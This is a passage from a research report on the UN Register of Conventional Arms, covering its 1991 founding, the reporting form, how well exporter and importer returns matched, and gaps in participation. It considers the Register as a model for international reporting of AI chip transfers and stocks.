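# The UN Register of Conventional Arms as a template for reporting AI chip transfers and stocks

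## What the Register records and why it is compared with AI chip reporting

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a public record of the international trade in heavy weapons. Every year the UN asks its 193 member states how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and similar weapons they exported and imported in the previous calendar year, and with which countries. The UN General Assembly created the Register in December 1991, and governments filed their first reports in 1993. Reporting is voluntary. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the Register, counts 175 states that have reported at least once, but only 75 reported in 2025 (UNODA 2026). In January 2026 the United States ordered its withdrawal from the Register.

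AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. A handful of countries make them, and they cross borders in large numbers. Governments have begun to treat them as a strategic good, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. No international body keeps a record of who has them. The UN Register of Conventional Arms is such a record for weapons, and Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, calls it the only global transparency instrument for arms transfers. That makes it the natural precedent to study when considering a register of chips.

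### What a state sends each year

A state's annual report to the Register is called its return. The standard form has one sheet for exports and one for imports. Each line covers one flow of weapons and gives the category, the other country, the number of items, the country of origin if the exporter did not make the weapons, and any place where they stopped on the way. The form has a column for remarks but none for the price. Poland's return for 2017, which Wezeman uses as an example, had four lines for tanks: 23 to Czechia, three to Germany, one to the United States and seven of another type to the United States.

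The seven categories of weapon are:

- I: battle tanks
- II: armoured combat vehicles, such as those that carry infantry
- III: large-calibre artillery systems, including mortars and multiple rocket launchers
- IV: combat aircraft, with or without a crew
- V: attack helicopters, likewise
- VI: warships, including submarines
- VII: missiles and missile launchers

The UN chose these seven categories because an army can hardly mount an offensive without such weapons. Each category has a written threshold (a battle tank must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes, for example), and expert groups have changed several thresholds since 1991. Small arms and light weapons, which range from pistols to portable anti-tank launchers, are the "plus one" in the UN's "seven-plus-one" formula. The UN asks states in a position to do so to report them alongside the seven, but a state may leave them out.

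Governments largely decide how much detail each entry in the Register gives. UNODA's *El comercio de armas notificado en el mundo* (2023), a guide for the officials who prepare returns, gives the example of a hypothetical export of 500 missiles and six launchers. The exporter can meet the requirement by entering "506", but it may also list the two quantities separately and name both models under remarks. Real returns vary in the same way. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) compares two entries for 2021, in which Belarus declared four MiG-29 fighters to Serbia, while Russia declared twelve combat aircraft to Vietnam without naming the type.

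Under the Register, a transfer usually means that a weapon crosses a border and that title to it and control over it pass to another state. The change in title and control matters more than the movement. If a country stations tanks abroad with its own battalion and later sells them to the host, both governments should report a transfer, although the tanks have not moved. If it ships twenty more tanks to that battalion and keeps title and control, neither government reports anything. Gifts and barter count as much as sales. Weapons on order count only once delivered, and components do not count, though a complete weapon in kit form does.

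A state that neither exported nor imported anything in the seven categories can say so in a nil return. Without nil returns, an outsider couldn't tell a country that had nothing to report from one that chose not to report. To spare small states the annual paperwork, UNODA also accepts a rolling nil return, which is valid for three years if the government does not intend to trade in major weapons during that time.

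The General Assembly *requests* that states report their arms exports and imports. It only *invites* them to report their holdings (the weapons they already possess), their procurement through national production (the weapons they buy from their own industry) and their policies. If a country buys a hundred tanks abroad, both it and the seller are asked to report them, but a country that builds a hundred tanks at home need not report them at all. Holtom and colleagues describe this as discrimination against states that depend on imports, and every expert group that has reviewed the Register has discussed it.

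Returns for the previous calendar year are due by 31 May. Governments file them through an online tool, and UNODA publishes them in a database that anyone can search. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), provided only for consultation by representatives of member states and did not mention the public.

### The idea behind it

Diplomats class the Register as a confidence-building measure, a step meant to lower mistrust between states without limiting their forces, often by exchanging information. The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to notify one another of major military activities. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the practice back to the hotline that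 Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 so their leaders could talk during a crisis.

Suppose a government sees its neighbour buying weapons but does not know how many. Its planners guess high because guessing low is too dangerous, and the government buys weapons to match. The neighbour sees those purchases and does the same. If both had published what they bought, each could have planned using the reported figures. The General Assembly described the problem as one of "dangerous misperceptions about the intentions of States". SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute that also tracks the arms trade from open sources, describes governments using Register returns in consultations with one another to avoid miscalculation and exaggerated threats.

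The other argument for the Register is early warning. If several years of returns show a country's missile imports climbing steeply, its neighbours and the UN can raise the matter before there is a war. UNODA also hopes that governments will show more restraint if they know their purchases will become public.

These benefits do not always occur together. Publication reassures a neighbour only when the true figure is lower than the one it feared. If the figure is higher, the return serves as a warning, and the neighbour may respond by arming faster. The warning can also come late, because a tank transferred in January need not appear in a return until the end of May the following year, almost seventeen months later.

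The Register does not directly restrain states. In the founding resolution, the General Assembly called for "due restraint" in the arms trade but set no ceilings, and it reaffirmed the right of states to acquire arms for their defence. The Register has no inspectors, unlike late Cold War agreements in Europe such as the Vienna Document of 1990, which provided for inspections on the ground. Its only built-in check is that it asks both parties to report the same transfer, so anyone can make a mirror comparison between the exporter's figure and the importer's.

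### AI chips and the route they take

An AI chip is designed to multiply large tables of numbers and add up the results very fast. Current AI models consist mostly of these calculations. Many of the calculations can run at the same time, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units finishes them much faster than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. A well-known example is the H100, which the American company Nvidia announced in 2022.

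Developers train an advanced AI model on thousands of chips, joined by fast connections and run together for weeks or months. Meta reported in 2024 that it had used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest of its Llama 3 models. Models have generally become more capable as developers used more computation to train them, so the number of chips a company can gather affects how capable a model it can build, and how soon. Running a model also takes computation, and a company with twice as many chips can serve roughly twice as many users, or put twice as many copies of the model to work on a problem. A count of chips is therefore a rough measure of a company's capacity, as a count of tanks is for an army, though in both cases a good deal also depends on the people who use them.

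Before a chip reaches a data centre it passes through the hands of several companies, usually in several countries.

- **The designer** draws up the circuits and as a rule owns no factory that could make them. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design chips for sale. Google and Amazon design their own, largely for their own data centres, and Huawei does the same work in China.
- **The chip factory**, or foundry, prints the design onto wafers of silicon. For most advanced AI chips the foundry is TSMC, whose main plants are in Taiwan. Its most advanced production lines depend on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells.
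- **The memory maker** supplies high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC or a specialist packaging company then mounts processor and memory on a common base, and the result is what the trade sells as one AI chip.
- **The server assembler** builds the chips into computers, often eight to a machine. Many of the large assemblers, such as Foxconn and Quanta, are Taiwanese companies with plants in other countries as well.
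- **The data centre** houses the servers, powers them and cools them. Its owner may be the AI developer itself or a cloud company that rents computing time to customers anywhere in the world.

A chip can therefore cross three or four borders, and change owners about as often, before anyone switches it on.

### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

The Register is attractive as a model partly because AI chips, like tanks, are physical objects. They come off a production line, are hard to make in secret in large numbers, and have to be shipped. Governments that want to know about one another's AI work could also ask about software, data or the skill of researchers, but nobody can count those at a port.

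Another attraction of the Register as a model is that a few countries export most major arms. The Register depends on this more than its founders may have intended. Wezeman calculates that ten countries accounted for 89 per cent of the volume of major arms exports in 2013–17, and nine of the ten filed a return for 2017. That year 29 exporting states named 86 recipients, of which only 33 had filed returns of their own. The Register has data on the other 53 because their suppliers reported. UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90 per cent of the world's arms trade by volume, based on the fairly steady reporting of the largest exporters. Advanced AI chips come from even fewer places, and most buyers have to import them, so a few willing exporters could in principle report most of the world's supply.

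The same concentration complicates reporting because, under UNODA's guide, governments should report only transfers between UN member states, and Taiwan is not one.

Chip ownership also complicates the comparison. Armies own their tanks, and a defence ministry should be able to count its own purchases. Most AI chips belong to private companies, which treat the number and location of their chips as commercial secrets. A company can also rent time on chips in a foreign data centre without owning or importing them. Such a rental does not resemble a transfer as the Register defines it.

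AI chips, unlike battle tanks, also have civilian uses. A country that learns its neighbour has acquired 200 tanks knows roughly what they could do to it, but the same AI chip can run a customer-service program or analyse satellite photographs for an air force. The 1991 General Assembly resolution that founded the Register also asked the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, to work on openness about transfers of "high technology with military applications". The Register's seven categories do not include such technology.

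Chips also become outdated much faster than weapons. A tank delivered in 1992 may still be in service, but only two years after announcing the H100, Nvidia announced the B200, which does more than twice as many operations per second. A register that counted each chip as one item would miss this difference, and a return that arrives seventeen months after a delivery would describe hardware the buyer might already be replacing.

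Puscas notes that states with very different positions on autonomous weapons have all spoken in favour of confidence-building measures, but she finds that they have barely discussed what such measures for AI would contain. An exchange of data on chips is one candidate, and the Register is the nearest thing to a trial of it. For more than thirty years the UN has asked governments to declare sensitive hardware, and they have complied fully, partly or not at all. What did that achieve, and what do the Register's design and record imply for an international exchange of data on AI chips?

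## 1988 to 1992: the Gulf War and the founding of the Register

Governments had tried to publish figures on the arms trade long before 1991, with little success. The United Nations' *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* (1991), which led directly to the Register, reviewed these earlier attempts.

After the First World War, the peace conference drew up a convention at Saint-Germain that would have had governments send copies of their arms export licences to a central office of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, for publication. Twenty-three states signed it, but the arms-producing countries had decided to ratify it together or not at all, and it never took effect because the United States stayed out. The League instead published a yearbook of arms trade statistics from 1925 to 1938. The last volume covered 60 countries but gave only the value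 of the arms. It also left out nearly all tanks, warships, military aircraft and heavy artillery, because the national trade figures it used hardly covered them.

At a League of Nations conference in Geneva in 1925, delegates discussed a stricter system of export licences and published statistics. They disagreed because it would make arms transfers public but not arms production, and the rules never gained legal force. At the UN, Malta proposed a system of publicity in 1965, and Denmark and three other states raised the idea of a register in 1968, both without result. The disagreement over production recurred in 1976, when thirteen countries asked the General Assembly for a study of the arms trade. After members widened the draft to cover production, a majority voted to adjourn the debate.

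*Arms Watch* (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf, 1993) estimates that the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of world arms exports by value during the Cold War, so no scheme could achieve much without them. The two countries held four rounds of talks on arms transfers in 1977 and 1978 and then gave up.

### The 1988 request and the experts' study

The successful attempt began in November 1988, when Colombia and Italy introduced separate draft resolutions on the arms trade. Their sponsors merged the two, and the General Assembly adopted the result on 7 December as resolution 43/75 I. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to have governmental experts study ways of promoting "transparency" in arms transfers, but it did not yet require anyone to publish anything.

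Eighteen experts met four times between January 1990 and July 1991. The United States, the Soviet Union and importers such as Egypt, Indonesia and Peru each sent an official. France and China, both large exporters, had no expert in the group. Ian McDonald, who headed the British defence ministry's secretariat for arms exports, chaired the last two sessions.

The experts distinguished openness, a state's general policy of publishing military information, from transparency, the systematic provision of specific information under an international arrangement. They thought transparency was feasible only when participating countries find that it serves their security interests. They thought it would help most in regions where mistrust had built up, but admitted that it might be hardest to introduce there. They also thought reporting would be easier for exporters than for importers, whose own security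 was more directly at stake, though most exporters would give details only if their customers agreed.

They declined to write an all-purpose definition of an arms transfer. They were unsure whether an unarmed helicopter or a crate of spare parts counts as arms. Defining arms by who buys them would not work either, since armies also buy fuel and medical supplies. They called equipment with both military and civilian uses, which includes AI chips, a "contentious problem" and did not resolve it. Their main recommendation, which all eighteen approved, was that the UN should set up a universal register of arms transfers as soon as possible, designed to start promptly and expand later.

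### Iraq's arms imports and the invasion of Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, six days after the experts' second session ended. When they met again on 21 January 1991, an American-led coalition had been bombing Iraq for four days.

Iraq fought Iran from 1980 to 1988 and became one of the world's largest arms importers. The Soviet Union was its largest supplier, and France and China supplied much of the rest. By most estimates, Iraq had more than 5,000 tanks when it invaded Kuwait, whose army had about 16,000 men. France and other governments that had sold Iraq weapons then had troops facing those weapons. Wezeman, George and Wezeman (2024), in *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia*, credit the war with creating an unprecedented international consensus that a build-up of advanced weapons can be a major factor in the outbreak of armed conflict.

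Iraq's build-up supports the case for a register less directly than governments suggested. Each supplier knew what it had sold to Iraq, and SIPRI and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency both published yearly estimates of the arms trade, which the UN's experts used to describe its trends. The main failure was that several governments kept selling to Iraq while its build-up was visible to anyone. A register would have added a public, official total of those sales, compiled from the suppliers' own declarations. Without one, a government that wanted to raise the matter could cite only outside estimates. But a count of finished weapons would still have missed the foreign machinery and chemicals that went into Iraq's own missile and poison gas programmes.

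### The resolution of 9 December 1991

British Prime Minister John Major proposed a UN arms register to his European Community partners in April 1991. Japanese Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu announced in May that his government would bring a resolution to the General Assembly, and the G7 leaders backed the idea at their London summit in July. That autumn, the Community's members and Japan led the drafting of a joint text in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

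The main objection was again that the register would leave out production. On 14 November Egypt tabled amendments, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1991), calling for a "comprehensive" register that would also cover arms production, stockpiles, delivery systems and transfers of arms technology. Egypt had a clear reason to want this, since it imported most of its weapons. A register of transfers alone would list nearly everything it acquired but much less of what its neighbour Israel acquired, because Israel had its own arms industry. Most observers also believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, which a register of conventional arms would leave out.

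The sponsors met this objection partly with promises. The final resolution has 21 operative paragraphs, of which these matter most:

- In paragraphs 1 and 2 the Assembly set out the aims: more confidence and stability, help for states in exercising restraint, and the prevention of "excessive and destabilizing" accumulations of arms.
- In paragraph 7 it asked the Secretary-General to set up a "universal and non-discriminatory" Register in New York.
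- In paragraph 8 it asked for a panel of technical experts to work out the procedures, and to report on ways to expand the Register early with further categories, holdings and procurement through national production.
- In paragraph 9 it called on all member states to report exports and imports every year. In paragraph 10 it invited them to add their holdings and national procurement, "pending the expansion of the Register".
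- In paragraph 11 it scheduled a review by a group of governmental experts in 1994.
- In paragraphs 12 to 15 it passed the accumulation of arms, high technology with military uses and weapons of mass destruction to the Conference on Disarmament.

So reporting on production and stockpiles, both on Egypt's list, became optional, with a promise of later expansion, and the issue of arms technology went to another forum. Chalmers and Greene (1997) confirm in *Developing the UN Register* that the founders expected the Register to grow beyond transfers. The UN General Assembly dealt with the illicit arms trade in a separate companion resolution, adopted three days earlier, which described the trade as clandestine by nature and therefore beyond the reach of a register.

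An annex set out the seven categories (with size limits that later expert groups revised), a start date of 1 January 1992 and a deadline of 30 April 1993 for the first returns. The Assembly did not define an "excessive and destabilizing" accumulation in the text or say who should decide when one had occurred.

Of the 166 member states, 150 voted for the resolution and none against. Cuba and Iraq abstained, and fourteen states did not vote, among them Myanmar, Laos and Viet Nam. A vote in favour committed a government to very little, because it could still choose each year whether to report.

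### The permanent members' talks and their collapse

While the Assembly was working on the Register, the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia, Britain, France and China) were attempting something more ambitious, which was to restrain their own arms sales to the Middle East, where they were the main suppliers. President George H. W. Bush proposed this in May 1991, and the five met in Paris in July. In London in October they adopted common guidelines, promising to avoid sales that would prolong a conflict or bring destabilising weapons into a region. They also undertook to inform one another of transfers to the Middle East of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, military aircraft, warships and certain missiles, which are almost the same weapons that the Register covers.

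The five permanent members of the Security Council could not agree on when to inform one another of arms sales. Notice before a sale would give the other four time to object or make a competing offer, while notice after delivery would only record the transfer. China resisted advance notice, and a meeting in Washington in May 1992 ended without a settlement.

On 2 September 1992, during his re-election campaign, Bush announced at the F-16 fighter factory in Fort Worth, Texas, that the United States would sell 150 of the planes to Taiwan. China regarded this as a breach of the 1982 communiqué, in which the United States had promised to gradually reduce its arms sales to the island. China stopped attending the talks, and they never resumed.

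The Register survived the same dispute, probably in good part because of its looser design. The five were trying to influence sales before they happened, so one angry member could halt the effort. The Register only records deliveries after the event, and a state that doesn't take part leaves a gap in the data without preventing others from reporting. The comparison is awkward for AI chips, because Taiwan and China would be central to any scheme that gave exporters advance notice of each other's sales.

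### The 1992 panel: what counts as a transfer

The panel of technical experts the Assembly had requested finished its work in July 1992. According to UNODA (2026), which still issues the panel's procedures to governments, the panel "did not attempt to define arms transfers" and only clarified what "import" and "export" meant for the Register. In practice the clarification serves as a definition, and it is the source of the Register's requirement that a transfer involve both the movement of equipment and a change in title and control.

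Title is legal ownership, and control is the power to decide how the equipment is used. The 1991 experts had relied on control alone, which already exempted weapons that a state sends to its own forces abroad. Requiring title as well narrows the test, because a lease passes control without title and so, on a strict reading, does not count as a transfer.

The panel let each government decide by its own criteria when a transfer has taken effect. Baroness Chalker, a British minister, told the House of Lords in January 1996 that Britain counted a transfer once the importing country had title and control of the equipment (Hansard, 1996). Another exporter might count the same kind of sale on the day the ship left port. If the ship sails in December and arrives in January, the two governments can both report honestly and still put the delivery in different years.

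### The reporting form

The panel also designed the form, which has these columns:

| Column | Export sheet | Import sheet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Category (I to VII) | Category (I to VII) |
| B | Final importer state | Exporter state |
| C | Number of items | Number of items |
| D | State of origin, if not the exporter | State of origin, if not the exporter |
| E | Intermediate location, if any | Intermediate location, if any |
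| Remarks | Description of item; comments on the transfer | Description of item; comments on the transfer |

Columns A, B and C make the mirror comparison possible, and columns D and E cover weapons that reach the buyer indirectly. Richard Needham, a British trade minister, saw a use for the form beyond confidence-building. He told MPs that the data would make it possible to trace the movement of significant military material (Hansard, 1992).

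The remarks were optional, and the panel also let governments be vague in column C. The practice of entering missiles and launchers as one total began with the panel, and the corrected version of the United Nations' *Report on the Register of Conventional Arms* (1992) includes an example of how to add them up. A neighbour cannot work out from such a total how many of the items are launchers, or how long the country could keep firing.

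The Assembly endorsed the panel's recommendations in December 1992 without a vote.

### Choices made to win wide support

The 1991 expert study group had set out a range of options, and governments mostly chose the mildest. The group had listed voluntary, politically binding and legally binding arrangements, and suggested starting with a voluntary one modelled on the UN's standard form for reporting military spending, which about 40 states used. A voluntary register needed no treaty or ratification and could begin before every state had joined. It therefore avoided the problem that had defeated the Saint-Germain convention, when one producer's absence was enough to stop all the others from going ahead. The drawback is that a government can stop reporting whenever it finds reporting inconvenient.

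Governments were just as cautious about detail. The United Nations study lists eight kinds of information that a register might collect, including price, performance and training. Its experts suggested starting with basic items such as supplier, recipient, date of delivery, type of weapon and quantity. The Register's form is less detailed than that, requiring a category instead of a type and a calendar year instead of a date. A return can therefore show that a country received 20 combat aircraft without showing whether they were new fighters or thirty-year-old ones, which is most of what a neighbour's air force would want to know.

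The founders did not provide for verification either. The experts had imagined that a consultative commission might eventually resolve conflicting reports, or that someone might verify them. Under the resolution, an exporter and an importer who report different numbers need not explain the difference. Governments that disliked declaring their weapons would have liked foreign inspectors even less. In his preface to *Arms Watch*, Ian Anthony, who led SIPRI's work on the arms trade, told critics that the choice was between a voluntary, limited register and none. The failures since 1919 are decent evidence for his view, although nobody tested how many votes a stricter draft would have lost in 1991.

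Only on publicity did governments go further than they had to. The European states that exchanged military data under their Cold War agreements shared it only with each other, and the Register's founding resolution provided only for consultation by member states. Yet the Secretary-General published the first returns in the autumn of 1993. Anthony wrote that the reason governments took "this uncharacteristic step remains unknown". Part of the reason may be that a bare count of tanks revealed little that was not already in SIPRI's yearbooks. Some supporters of the Register hoped its readers would act on the data. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out that the resolution did not restrict arms sales, and expected public pressure to restrain irresponsible buyers and sellers.

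## 1993 to 2001: the first returns and how well they matched

Most governments missed the first deadline, 30 April 1993. By 25 September, 78 of the 186 governments the Secretary-General had written to had replied, and Laurance and colleagues based the first evaluation of the Register on those replies. Late returns eventually brought the total for 1992 to 93. *The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (Keith, 1997) gives totals of 92, 96 and 93 for the next three years. According to *Transparency in arms transfers* (Bromley and Wezeman), more than 100 states reported each year in the early 2000s, and the number peaked at around 125 for 2001 before a long decline.

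Chalmers and Greene (1994), two peace researchers at the University of Bradford, found that at least seven of the 80 states in the first annual report had not filled in the form. Nigeria wrote that a fire had destroyed its records, and South Africa, then under a UN arms embargo, replied that it would be inappropriate to report. The UN counted both as participants. Georgia sent a nil return, but added that separatists on its territory had imported a great number of weapons from Russia.

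Of the 19 countries that SIPRI listed as exporters of major weapons in 1992, only North Korea and South Africa did not report their exports to the UN. Laurance and colleagues calculated that the reporting exporters accounted for 98 per cent of the trade by value, and the reporting importers for about 65 per cent. Both figures assume that every government that sent a return listed everything it had traded. Many did not, so the real coverage was lower.

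The returns still contained new information. In the preface to the book by Laurance and colleagues, Ian Anthony wrote that what the Register revealed about the arms trade was probably its least interesting aspect, since it confirmed what people already knew, but the chapters that follow are more positive. China declared 106 artillery pieces sent to Iran, Bulgaria 210 sent to Syria, and France 175 sent to Saudi Arabia, none of which SIPRI had on file. In total, governments declared 1,676 large artillery systems for 1992, against 564 in SIPRI's records. They declared fewer combat aircraft than SIPRI recorded, 270 against 447, partly because they left out armed training aircraft.

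### Comparing the two sides of a transfer

In 1992 Italy reported exporting six MB-339C aircraft to New Zealand, and New Zealand reported importing six from Italy, a successful mirror comparison. The same year, the United States reported sending 492 tanks to Greece, but Greece reported receiving 347. The returns differed by 145 tanks even though the two countries were NATO allies and neither had an obvious reason to mislead the other.

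The American and Greek figures matched for a batch of 72 howitzers, which were part of the redistribution of weapons under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The treaty limited how many heavy weapons each country could keep. Laurance and colleagues noticed that the two countries' figures agreed for transfers of this kind and disagreed for others, probably because the treaty already required both governments to keep exact counts, so their officials had a common figure to copy.

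To measure agreement across the whole Register, Laurance and colleagues took the 159 transfers in the export returns and added 33 that appeared only in import returns. They then sorted the 192 transfers by what the other country had said:

- In 51 cases (27 per cent) the two sides gave the same number, or numbers within 15 per cent of each other.
- In 17 cases (9 per cent) both sides reported the transfer but their numbers were further apart.
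- In 73 cases (38 per cent) the other country had sent a return but left this transfer out.
- In 51 cases (27 per cent) the other country had sent no return.

The result depends heavily on whether one counts deals or weapons. The two sides confirmed only 12 per cent of the weapons, because Brazil had reported 50,328 artillery rockets for Saudi Arabia, which sent no return. Without that deal, the share rises to 39 per cent. Only 329 of the 1,733 tanks, or 19 per cent, belonged to deals on which the two sides agreed, so the book's summary overstates the match by giving 90 per cent as the share of tanks that cross-checking could verify. Most of the other tanks belonged to deals like the Greek one, where both sides reported tanks but in different numbers.

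### No improvement in the 1990s

Many people expected the figures to converge as officials got used to the form. Keith, who had worked at SIPRI, repeated the comparison for the first four years, with a stricter margin of 10 per cent. The last column below is a further calculation from Keith's counts, leaving out transfers where one country sent no return and a few that went to UN peacekeepers, Taiwan or unnamed recipients.

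| Year of transfer | Transfers | Both sides agree | Numbers differ | One side left it out | One side sent no return | Agreement where both sent returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 193 | 56 (29%) | 16 | 64 | 57 | 41% |
| 1993 | 190 | 51 (27%) | 16 | 57 | 60 | 41% |
| 1994 | 209 | 57 (27%) | 12 | 82 | 52 | 38% |
| 1995 | 187 | 44 (24%) | 18 | 64 | 54 | 35% |

Chalmers and Greene reported a match rate of 42 per cent for 1996, compared with Keith's 24 per cent for 1995, but most of the difference comes from how they counted. Of the 152 transfers that exporters had reported, they kept only the 96 that went to countries with returns of their own, and 40 of those matched. Their figure is comparable to the last column of the table and close to the Register's initial rate. A year later, in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*, Chalmers and Greene (1999) found the rate "stuck at about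 40%".

The United States had the worst match rate among the significant exporters. Only 18 per cent of the exports it reported for 1996 matched its customers' returns, and 24 per cent of those for 1997. For 1995 it reported exporting 2,208 missiles and launchers to Greece, which reported importing 16. Since the United States accounted for around half of all reported exports, its poor record lowered the overall average.

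### Why the two sides disagreed

Germany reported that it had exported a submarine to South Korea in 1992, the year the two sides signed the papers. South Korea left it out of its 1992 return, and in early 1993 the submarine was still on sea trials in the North Sea and the Baltic under a German flag. Both returns followed the 1992 panel's rules.

**Definitions.** Greece listed seven frigates that it had leased from the United States, although strictly a lease does not count as a transfer. Turkmenistan reported exporting 530 tanks and 134 combat aircraft to Russia in 1996, but Russia reported receiving none. Chalmers and Greene suspected that Turkmenistan had listed the weapons it owned on the export form.

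States appear to have differed over what they had to report. Germany reported sending 5,574 rockets for multiple rocket launchers to France and Italy in 1992, but France stated that it had imported nothing that year, and Italy did not mention the rockets. Laurance and colleagues suspected that France and Italy did not regard the deliveries as imports because all three countries were partners in producing the weapon. Malta over-reported, declaring small patrol boats that almost certainly fell below the Register's threshold.

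Some mismatches were clerical mistakes. South Africa reported exporting two Impala aircraft to Cameroon in 1997, and Cameroon reported importing six. South Africa checked its records, found that it had made an error and sent the UN a correction. The founders hoped the Register would work this way, but the correction depended on one government choosing to check. Hungary declared 100 tanks from Belarus for 1996, and Belarus had still declared none when Chalmers and Greene wrote in October 1997.

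Laurance and colleagues found no evidence that any government had cheated, and concluded that all the discrepancies had other explanations. The conclusion is plausible, since many of the worst mismatches were between allies. But they inferred the explanations from the returns and from SIPRI's files, since no government had to account for its numbers. The 1992 panel had also told the UN Secretariat to file and distribute returns without checking them. A government could have hidden a shipment among the many errors.

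A mirror comparison also misses any transfer that both sides leave out. SIPRI had reliable reports that the United States delivered armed helicopters to the Philippines in 1992, but neither government declared them. Brazil and Colombia both omitted a delivery of Tucano training aircraft, which can carry weapons. Laurance and colleagues found these deliveries only because SIPRI had its own records.

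A perfect match does not prove that both figures are true. Chalmers and Greene noticed that Iran's returns always agreed exactly with what its suppliers had already declared. Iran may have kept good records, or it may have copied the suppliers' returns, which would make its own worthless as a check. Chalmers and Greene therefore thought a modest number of discrepancies was healthy.

Governments became more willing to describe what they had traded. In the Register's first year, 13 of the states reporting transfers gave only numbers, without naming the type of weapon. France began naming types in 1996, Britain in 1997 and the United States in 1998. By then only four states were still withholding them, and Russia was the only exporter among them. Naming types makes a mismatch easier to trace, because a reader can see whether two governments are describing the same missiles, but it did not immediately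 raise the match rate. Chalmers and Greene still saw signs of a maturing system. Wezeman (2003), in *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, was more critical, and titled one part of his review of the first ten years "Failure to provide useful data".

### Which states reported

Keith counted 60 states that reported in each of the first four years. They included 24 of the 30 leading arms suppliers on SIPRI's list and 34 of the 50 leading recipients. In the UN's group of Western states, between 89 and 100 per cent reported each year, compared with 13 to 20 per cent in Africa. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the share varied between 33 and 55 per cent, because many small countries reported one year and not the next. Most of them had no major weapons to declare and may have seen little point in saying so again.

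Few African governments reported, and Keith suggested this was because tanks and warships matter little in most African wars. That cannot be the whole explanation, because exporters declared major weapons sent to Angola, Botswana, Cameroon, Eritrea, Rwanda and Sudan in 1996, and none of the six sent a return. Until Cameroon declared its Impalas in 1998, South Africa was the only country in sub-Saharan Africa that had reported a transfer. The African governments that replied mostly had nothing to declare, so their nil returns gave a misleading impression of the region.

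Chalmers and Greene attributed fuller reporting partly to the spread of democracy, since parliaments and voters had come to expect the figures. Most of the reliable reporters were democracies, but Keith's list of 60 also includes China, Cuba and Indonesia under Suharto. These counts cannot separate the effect of democracy from the effects of wealth, alliances or an arms industry, because the rich Western exporters had all four. Most European governments also had a head start because they were already exchanging similar data with one another in confidence.

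### The Arab states' objection

The Middle East and North Africa took around 40 per cent of the world's arms deliveries in the mid-1990s, but only Israel and Iran in the region reported regularly. Egypt sent a return for 1992 and then stopped. Lebanon, Oman, Qatar and Tunisia also replied for 1992 but not for the next three years. Arab League members, led by Egypt, explained that they were dissatisfied because the register left out weapons of mass destruction.

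Egypt had wanted a broader register since 1991 and was still concerned about Israel. Most other governments refused to add nuclear weapons, some on principle and others because they feared the dispute would paralyse the Register. Argentina and Germany suggested a separate nuclear register in 1993 and 1994, but none was created.

The objection was serious, but it probably does not explain every missing return. Saudi Arabia did not reply even for 1992, when Egypt did. It published little about its armed forces and had its own reasons not to report.

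These countries' imports still became public through their suppliers' returns. Laurance and colleagues used only those returns to fill in the form that Saudi Arabia had not sent for 1992. It showed 483 armoured vehicles from Canada, Britain and the United States, 175 artillery pieces from France, 11 combat aircraft, and the Brazilian rockets. SIPRI's records list no other supplier of such weapons to Saudi Arabia that year. Keith used the same method to count 274 tanks and 32 combat aircraft for Egypt in 1995. But by not reporting, these governments gave up the chance to correct the record and left no importer's figure to compare with the supplier's.

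Some Arab states eased their opposition to the Register in 1998. Jordan and Qatar declared imports, and seven Arab governments, including Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, voted for the annual General Assembly resolution supporting the Register. Egypt and Algeria abstained.

### China's suspension over Taiwan

China reported to the Register for each of its first five years. China sometimes objected to the Register and called its demands close to a threat to national security, but it was becoming more open. In 1997 it named the type of an imported weapon for the first time, reporting 22 Su-27 fighters from Russia.

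The United States included weapons sent to Taiwan in its return in 1996 and again in 1997. China protested that these were "neither legitimate nor transfers between sovereign States" and asked the UN to delete such entries from future reports. In 1998 the United States moved them from the main table to a footnote, which listed 30 tanks, nine attack helicopters, 248 missiles and 60 F-16s from the sale President Bush had announced in 1992. The UN published the footnote with a disclaimer that it took no position on the legal status of any territory. China sent no return that year and made it clear that this was a protest.

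France's return for 1997 omitted the 24 Mirage fighters and three frigates it delivered to Taiwan that year. SIPRI estimated that these deliveries made up 62 per cent of France's arms exports in 1997.

Chalmers and Greene agreed that the case for listing these weapons was strong, since the Taiwan Strait was one of the most likely places for a war. But if the alternative was a Register without China, they advised the United States and France to publish the figures elsewhere, for example in reports to their own parliaments. They were concerned because China was a permanent member of the Security Council and other reluctant governments might follow its example. Iran, which bought many of its weapons from China, had not reported by March 1999 either, though it had often been late before.

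The dispute ended much as they had proposed. The United States stopped listing Taiwan, and in September 2007 China announced that it would resume reporting, starting with its 2006 transfers. China's returns are missing for the nine years from 1997 to 2005.

To bring China back, governments accepted a Register with a large gap in its data, since it leaves out everything Taiwan buys. SIPRI estimated that Taiwan was the world's largest arms importer in 1997. By the same estimates, China exported $170 million of arms that year, less than one per cent of the world total of $25.2 billion, although it was also a large importer. A chip register on the same terms would lose much more data, because it would leave out Taiwan, the main producer.

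## Changing what counts: revisions of the weapon categories, 1994 to 2025

Taiwan is missing from the Register because of its legal status. Many weapons are also missing, because governments need not report those that fall below a limit or outside a definition.

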